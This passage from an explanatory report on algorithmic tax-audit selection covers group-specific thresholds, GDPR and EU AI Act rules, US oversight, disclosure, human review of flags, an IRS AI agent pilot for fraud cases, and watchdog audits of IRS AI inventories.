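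A fairness constraint can also fail unnoticed. If the labels count people who never answered a letter as defaulters, the error rates that the network equalises will be wrong. The constraint is also enforced only on the training data, so the gap between groups may reappear among next year's taxpayers.

### Separate thresholds

The easiest correction to add to an existing model is to set a separate threshold for each group without changing the scores. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, using American consumer credit records from 2000 to 2021. They built a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to predict who would avoid falling 90 days behind on a debt over the following two years.

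Neither model used the borrower's location, but both predicted less well in lower-income areas, which the researchers defined as those with a median income below 80% of that of the surrounding metropolitan area or state. With a single threshold for approving loans, the boosted trees approved 85% of creditworthy people in these areas and 91% elsewhere.

The researchers then lowered the threshold in lower-income areas until the two rates matched, and tested the new thresholds on later data. Among people in those areas, the share who were creditworthy and approved rose from 58.6% to 68.2%. The share who were approved and later defaulted also rose, from 2.3% to 4.1%, and these defaults hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. Outcomes in other areas did not change.

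To measure the cost of closing the gap, the study counts each repaid loan as a gain of 1 and each default as a loss of 4. It reports that simulated profit fell by about 0.6%. But by the same formula, the changes in lower-income areas would have raised profit, because for every 100 people, 9.6 more repaid loans add 9.6 and 1.8 more defaults subtract 7.2. So the cost looks small, but the exact figure is doubtful.

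Meursault and colleagues suggest that lenders introduce separate thresholds together with a better model. Boosted trees with separate thresholds were more profitable than logistic regression with a single one, and the gap in approval rates for creditworthy people fell from 7 percentage points to zero. A tax agency about to replace an old model could similarly accept a smaller gain in detection in return for fewer needless audits of one group.

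A tax agency would raise the threshold for the group whose compliant members it flags too often. If the groups really do default at different rates, this can make the agency miss many defaulters. To reduce the minority's false positive rate from 16.9% to 5% in the calibrated example, the agency would have to stop flagging about 211 of the 300 minority members it had flagged, including 116 defaulters. It could also close only part of the gap between the groups' rates. The Philadelphia study tested thresholds a third and two thirds of the way to equal rates, and each step towards equality reduced profit.

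### The need for group data

Many agencies delete protected characteristics from their data in order to be fair, so it seems perverse to put them back. How much group data a correction needs varies a lot:

| Step | Whose group the agency needs to know |
|---|---|
| Testing for gaps and proxies | A sample of taxpayers |
| Dropping or coarsening features | A sample, to choose the features and check the result |
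| Including the group column only in training, or adding a constraint | Everyone in the training data |
| Subtracting the group average, or using separate thresholds | Everyone the model scores |

The legal objection is strongest for the last row. With separate thresholds, two people with identical returns and scores can get different treatment because of their group. Meursault and colleagues explain that American lending law generally forbids favouring one class of borrowers, even one that lenders used to discriminate against. In 2022 they left open whether lower thresholds for poorer neighbourhoods would be legal, but saw a possible route in special-purpose credit programmes, which can favour disadvantaged groups if the lender shows a need and has a written plan. Those rules are for lenders, but a taxpayer whom the IRS audited under a stricter threshold would have much the same complaint.

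Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a single threshold isn't neutral if the scores are less accurate for one group. That is a good reason to measure the gap and improve the model, but a weaker reason to treat individual taxpayers differently by race, especially if the agency has to guess their race. With a 50% cut-off, BIFSG would apply the wrong threshold to about a third of Black taxpayers, and about a third of the people it labelled Black would not be Black.

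Asking people directly would be more accurate, but some won't answer. Kallus and colleagues report that American health insurers lack race data on most of their members, partly because people fear the answer will count against them. Taxpayers have at least as much reason to worry when the agency asking also chooses whom to audit.

When testing a model, an agency can address much of this concern by keeping the data away from the people who select audits. In the IRS study, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in an isolated computer system, removed all information about voting and political parties, and gave the other researchers only anonymised results.

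## Legal duties, disclosure, human review and outside audits

A tax authority needs a legal basis for the data it uses to score people, and for any group data it uses to test the scores. In the EU, both depend mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also gives people rights against automated decisions, though governments can limit those rights for tax purposes. American rules mostly concern how the IRS manages its own AI, and they give taxpayers little to enforce in court.

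### Data minimisation and the exemptions for tax

Under the GDPR, a tax authority may process personal data to collect tax, but only the data it needs. If a less intrusive method would reasonably work as well, the authority has to use that.

The Dutch benefits model failed this test because it used nationality, when the relevant question was whether applicants were in the country lawfully. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues describe the alternative that the Dutch regulator suggested, a single yes-or-no indicator of whether a person was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or had a valid residence permit. A lawful resident from Morocco and a Dutch citizen would both have counted as "yes", so the indicator would have given the model much less information about where people came from.

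Tax authorities benefit from several exemptions. They can reuse data for a related purpose, so an invoice that a supplier submits to settle its own VAT can help score the customer. Governments can also restrict people's rights to see, correct or erase their data if this is necessary and proportionate for taxation. The GDPR protects only people, so if a café owner turns the business into a limited company, the company has no rights under it.

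Nezhad Nisi and colleagues' main complaint is that the GDPR rules out a grossly inaccurate or discriminatory model but doesn't set a standard of accuracy. An authority can use data on race if it shows that this is necessary and proportionate. The same provision could also let an authority hold data on ethnic origin purely to test its model, if national law provided for it.

### When a score counts as a decision

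Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without meaningful human involvement. An official who just ticks a box is not meaningfully involved. Tax authorities generally argue that the article doesn't cover their use of these models because an official decides whether to open an audit. Under an Italian ministerial decree, the inspector makes this decision autonomously, but on the basis of the model's score.

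A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakens that answer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking that in practice determines whom an authority checks could be an automated decision, even if an official signs the letter. The Dutch benefits department held back payments to people near the top of its ranking before any official had looked at their applications, so it would have struggled to argue that a person had decided.

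An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

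Both cases were about private credit scores. A government can authorise automated tax decisions by law if it provides safeguards, as Germany's tax code does. The code requires the authorities to choose enough cases at random for a full check, to have officials examine the cases the system flags, to let officials choose other cases themselves, and to review the system regularly. The random sample is the most valuable safeguard, because without it an authority can't learn about the people its model doesn't flag.

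### Indirect discrimination

A European authority can discriminate unlawfully without using a protected characteristic. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

In the two invented towns, flagging everyone in North put the minority at a disadvantage. Collecting tax is a legitimate aim, so the case would depend on whether using area was necessary. If the agency in the first town could find as many defaulters by using people's line of business, it would have trouble defending the use of area. In the second town, area predicts default only because of who lives there, which is a weak justification for using it.

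It is less clear which law a taxpayer could rely on. The EU's directive on racial equality covers areas such as employment, social protection and the supply of goods and services, but doesn't mention tax. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies when a country carries out EU law, which covers VAT but not most income tax. The European Convention on Human Rights covers tax more generally, because a tax interferes with a person's property.

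People outside the usual protected groups have weaker claims. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues consider a model that selects members of one profession, such as taxi drivers, unusually often. The drivers would have to persuade a court that their profession is a protected status and that the authority had no good reason to single them out, and the researchers expect them to struggle with both.

### eKasa and the need for a clear law

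In Slovakia, electronic cash registers send their data to the tax authority through a system called eKasa. The authority also ran the data through an algorithm that scored businesses for audits. In November 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled the scoring unlawful. It found that the law requiring businesses to send the data didn't permit the authority to use that data to score businesses.

The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of data about them. A law that limits this right has to make clear to citizens when and how the state may limit it. Business owners could not have learned from the eKasa law that an algorithm would process their sales.

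Some lawyers see eKasa and the Dutch SyRI judgment as evidence that human rights law can control these systems. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues disagree, because either parliament could have kept its system by describing in law how it worked and adding a check for discrimination. They are right that neither judgment would reduce the number of innocent people audited. But outsiders had neither a public description nor a discrimination check in either case, so requiring both would be a considerable improvement.

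British law requires much less. HMRC runs its Connect system under its general management powers, and no law specifically covers it. After two tribunals disagreed about whether a computer could perform tasks that the law assigned to an "officer", a higher tribunal decided in 2019 that it could. Parliament confirmed this in 2020, so a computer can now open an inquiry, and some inquiries can go back 20 years. HMRC has no legal duty to test Connect routinely. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues think these arrangements probably comply with the European Convention, though this is a prediction rather than a ruling.

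### How the AI Act treats tax

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, check data quality and allow for human oversight. Public bodies that use them must assess the effects on fundamental rights and, in most cases, register the system.

These duties don't apply to most tax models. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing whom to audit, and according to recital 59 in its preamble, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk. Systems for investigating crimes or deciding on welfare benefits do count. The Dutch benefits model would therefore be high-risk today, but a model that scored the same person's income tax return would not, even if it used the same features and belonged to the same authority.

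David Hadwick, a tax scholar, criticises these carve-outs in *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2024). He points out that a risk model can detect a possible underpayment but not the intention that would make it a crime. The authority learns about intention only by investigating, so the same score can lead to a request for a receipt or to a prosecution. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues do not conclude from this that every tax model is high-risk, because recital 59 is so explicit. The argument they reject is that any tax model might uncover a crime.

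The carve-out may also make it harder to test for bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act let makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. A tax authority outside the high-risk category needed some other legal permission to use such data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the provision to other systems.

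The same proposal would delay the duties for the listed high-risk uses, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, to December 2027 at the latest. The delay would affect benefits and criminal investigations but not ordinary audit selection, which is exempt from these duties. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, so Nezhad Nisi and colleagues advise authorities to prepare for this.

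The EU AI Act's bans, in force since February 2025, contain no general exception for tax. One bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them worse, either in an unrelated context or to a disproportionate degree. This ban probably doesn't cover scoring people by how late they file their tax returns, but it might cover a model that scores them by their friendships on social media.

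### American rules

In 2015, the US Congress wrote ten taxpayer rights into law, including the right to a fair and just tax system, and required the IRS commissioner to make sure that staff respect them. But in 2018 a federal court in California ruled that the law created no new rights that a taxpayer could enforce, and rejected Facebook's attempt to use it to get its case before the IRS's appeals office.

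The Constitution offers little protection against proxy discrimination either. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1976, people who accuse the government of racial discrimination have generally had to prove that it was intentional. A Black taxpayer could show that the IRS audits Black people at three times the rate of others and still lose, because the IRS doesn't record race and doesn't appear to have intended that result.

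In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, the American counterpart of the rules on indirect discrimination. It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The order can't repeal an act of Congress, and it doesn't forbid the IRS to measure racial disparities in its audits. But it removes much of the legal pressure to act on the results, which was already weak for tax audits.

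The most specific federal rules on AI are in an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. They cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The previous administration used the label "rights- and safety-impacting", according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology.

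Audit selection seems to fit the definition fairly well, but the agency decides which of its own systems to label that way. Like other internal guidance, the memo binds agencies but generally gives taxpayers no rights they can enforce in court, so whether it works depends on auditors inside the government.

### What agencies can publish without helping evaders

Several countries let tax authorities keep their models secret so that evaders can't game them. Germany's tax code forbids publishing details of risk systems if this could endanger the uniformity and legality of taxation. American law lets the IRS withhold the standards it uses to select returns if disclosing them would seriously harm enforcement. Canada requires explanations for many automated government decisions but, as Nezhad Nisi and colleagues note, exempts risk management by the tax administration.

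Disclosing how a model works can help people game it, but the risk depends on which feature is disclosed. The Dutch benefits model treated rents divisible by ten as a warning sign, and a cheat who knew this could easily enter €751 instead of €750. If taxpayers learned that filing late raises their score, some would file on time, which is what the agency wants. If they learned that the model used their age or the age of their citizen service number, they could not change either one.

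So secrecy is easiest to defend for features that are cheap to fake. Many of the features most likely to stand in for ethnic origin, such as neighbourhood or time in the country, are hard to change, which makes them the ones an agency has least reason to hide. An agency could reasonably divide its information like this:

| Information | Use to an evader | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts and what kind of model it is | Very little | Everyone |
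| Flag rates and error rates for each group | None | Everyone |
| Features that are hard to change, such as age or area | Very little | Everyone |
| Types of data source | Some, since a trader could switch to cash | Everyone, in general terms |
| Features that are easy to fake, weights and thresholds | A lot | Courts and outside auditors |
| Why the agency selected a particular taxpayer | Some | That taxpayer, once the check is open |

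The agency can also reduce the damage from a leak by choosing some audits at random. Even an evader who knows the whole model then can't be sure of avoiding an audit.

The last row of the table is the most disputed. Daly explains in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration* that people can't practically challenge any decision without knowing the reasons for it. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues argue that taxpayers currently get no meaningful explanation of why they were chosen for an audit, so tax authorities now have a chance to give better reasons.

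Górski and others studied a fraud model developed with the Buenos Aires tax authority. They found that current methods of explaining such a model are not yet good enough for tax decisions, but that a combination of methods could reach the required standard. Critics object that these explanations are guesses made after the decision. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues answer that courts also reconstruct officials' reasoning after a decision, through documents and cross-examination.

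A network has one advantage over a human official, because an auditor can change the taxpayer's postcode, rerun the model and see exactly how the score changes. But this requires access to the model, which the taxpayer doesn't have.

### What a reviewer must see and be able to change

European data protection regulators say that a reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. For a tax flag, this means the reviewer needs to see:

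- the taxpayer's return and original documents, not just a risk score
- the reason for the flag, and which record it came from
- how often flags of this kind turn out to be wrong

The reviewer also has to be able to drop the case, release the refund and correct the record that caused the flag. Otherwise, the same mistake may get the person flagged again next year. The Dutch official who checked a benefit application could clear it but couldn't see why the model had picked it, and a reviewer needs to be able to do both.

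An agency can check whether its reviewers are screening flags by counting how many flagged people they clear before opening an audit. In the earlier example, where 5% of filers default and the Spanish network's error rates apply, about 74 of every 100 people flagged are compliant. Reviewers won't clear all 74, because some cases take a full audit to resolve, but if they clear only two of the 100, they are probably just passing the flags on.

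There is little direct evidence on whether tax officials defer to scores. Norwegian officials left most of the VAT returns their models flagged unchecked, so they felt free to ignore the models. Dutch benefits staff reportedly agreed with their model about nearly all the applications it selected, but this could mean the model was good or that staff trusted it too much. To tell the difference, an agency could give two groups of officials the same files, show the scores to only one group, and compare their decisions.

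*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three similar experiments in the Netherlands, though not on tax. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair and did not find this effect, perhaps because the affair had made them more careful.

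These results suggest that blind trust in computers is a smaller problem than people often assume. In tax cases, the possible effect of stereotypes is more worrying, because a reviewer who shares the model's bias won't correct it.

### Officials against an algorithm in Senegal

Human review may also make decisions less accurate. During the first digital property tax census in Dakar, Senegal, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr experimentally varied how much property valuations relied on officials and how much on an algorithm, then compared the results with values set by professional assessors (summary reproduced in Speck 2026, *IFS Working Paper*).

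The algorithm made the valuations more accurate and fairer, both between owners of similar houses and between owners of cheap and expensive ones. Methods that combined officials with the algorithm did worse than rules alone. The officials' valuations were worse because the officials knew too little about property values, not because they were colluding with owners. For a given tax liability, owners didn't mind whether an algorithm had been involved.

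This challenges the assumption that adding a person always helps. It also supports Daly's argument that AI can make officials apply the law more consistently, as well as threaten people's rights. But valuing a house is easier than predicting who has hidden income, because an assessor can inspect the house and supply a benchmark. Owners who accept an algorithm's valuation also might not accept an algorithm that marks them as suspects.

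In Norway, by contrast, VAT checks that officials chose themselves found errors more often than checks chosen mainly by models. The Norwegian staff could draw on experience, while the officials in Dakar were guessing at prices. Reviewers seem to help most when they have information that the model lacks.

Review also allows individual errors to be corrected, even when an algorithm is accurate on average. If the algorithm in Dakar was right about 99 houses but recorded an extra floor on the hundredth, the owner of that house would need someone who could look at it and change the record.

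### An agent that builds fraud cases

The IRS is piloting a tool that would change what its reviewers see. In *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, Bracken (2026) reports on a talk and interview that Jim Clifford, an IRS director, gave on 13 November 2026. The IRS already uses machine learning to find unusual returns. It then sorts these returns and compares them with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high.

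The new tool is an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. After the flag, it would organise the correspondence, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends in, build a case and hand it to an employee for a decision. Clifford said that people would always make the judgements. He gave no date for deployment, but the IRS intends to extend the tool to other areas if the pilot succeeds.

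Other AI agents at the IRS have similar limits. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) quotes their supplier, Salesforce, as saying that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money.

These limits are useful, but they don't guarantee a meaningful review. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives an invented example. The IRS puts a woman's return on hold. She explains that she has changed address and sends her employer's letter, her lease and a utility bill as proof. The tool summarizes all this as "address documents provided", and a busy employee who reads only the summary doesn't lift the hold. The woman has no way of knowing whether the summary left out her employer's letter.

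It isn't publicly known whether IRS employees will get the original pages along with the summary, or whether the IRS will keep the summaries for later checks. Both would cost little. The IRS could also have employees decide a random sample of cases from the full file, without the summary, and see how often the outcome changes. It should compare the results by group, because summaries may be less reliable for people who write in poor English or send photographs of crumpled documents.

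Clifford also said that the IRS is 99% accurate at stopping identity theft refund fraud. If this means that it stops 99% of attempts, that is impressive, but the figure doesn't show how many honest people have their refunds held and have to send in their leases and utility bills.

### Registers and outside audits of the IRS

Registers matter because outsiders can't question a system they don't know exists. American agencies must publish inventories of their AI. In a March 2026 report, GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 126 uses in the IRS's inventory, 65 of which the IRS had not publicly reported. That leaves 61, the number FedScoop found in the Treasury's public list. A supplement by GAO (2026) describes 57 uses from the internal inventory that could be made public.

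Even the internal list was incomplete. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the use would benefit the agency, and several contracted AI tools meant to help build criminal cases were missing. Such tools can do the most harm to a taxpayer, and some would probably count as high-risk in the EU. GAO also found that the IRS had cut staff and planned to use more AI without identifying the skills it needed. According to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*, GAO made eight recommendations, including better quality checks on the inventory, and the IRS agreed to all of them.

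A May 2025 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA, found that a high percentage of the audits chosen by the IRS's selection models ended with no change to the tax, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. TIGTA thinks the IRS could improve the models by feeding audit results back into them. This could spare many compliant people an audit, but the IRS would have to correct the results for selective labels.

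A later TIGTA audit, issued in September 2026, was about managing risk. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that the auditors looked at five AI uses and that only one had any documents on how staff had tested it. The IRS unit in charge said it had checked the data for its AI uses but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks.

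Five is a small sample, and missing documents don't prove that the models were untested or biased. Still, nobody outside the unit can examine a check that left no record, and the unit will struggle to repeat it when the data change. TIGTA warned that without written procedures the models could produce inaccurate or biased results.

The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures for checking data and told TIGTA that it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact systems it was already using. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, notes that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. An assessment done after a system is in use can still find problems, but taxpayers will already have been exposed to them.

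### Guidelines or enforceable rules

Nezhad Nisi and colleagues propose 11 guidelines for tax authorities. Several ask for the same things as the auditors do, such as regular testing, monitoring for bias and human oversight throughout a system's life. Others go further:

- Authorities should involve citizens and businesses when they develop a system.
- They should keep the number of innocent people they audit as low as is feasible.
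- In disputed or difficult cases, taxpayers should get a second opinion from a person.
- An official who relies on an AI system to make a decision against a taxpayer should have to understand it fully and explain it in plain terms.
- Authorities should not use AI to disguise a policy choice that shifts power from taxpayers to the state.

In the Dutch benefits affair, the all-or-nothing repayment rule was a policy choice, so improving the model would not have changed it.

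The guidelines would not be legally binding, at least at first. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues argue that some of them are hard to turn into legal duties, that existing law already covers others, and that the technology is changing too fast to set fixed rules now. The tax law committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, took the opposite position in 2024. In the title of its report, it called for "legal, justiciable and enforceable safeguards", meaning rules that taxpayers can enforce in court.

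The committee has the better case on the basics. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues themselves complain that HMRC alone decides how to check Connect's accuracy, and a voluntary guideline would not change that. The IRS had to meet requirements from the White House budget office and still had no testing documents for four of the five systems that TIGTA examined, so advice seems unlikely to have worked better.

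Some of the guidelines work better as advice than as law. A court would struggle to decide whether an authority had consulted enough citizens or had made its false positive rate as low as "feasible". But it could easily decide whether the authority had tested its model for differences between groups, kept the results, told a taxpayer why it had selected them, and let an independent auditor run the model. Lawmakers could impose these duties without predicting how the technology will develop, and an authority could meet all of them without publishing anything that would help tax evaders.
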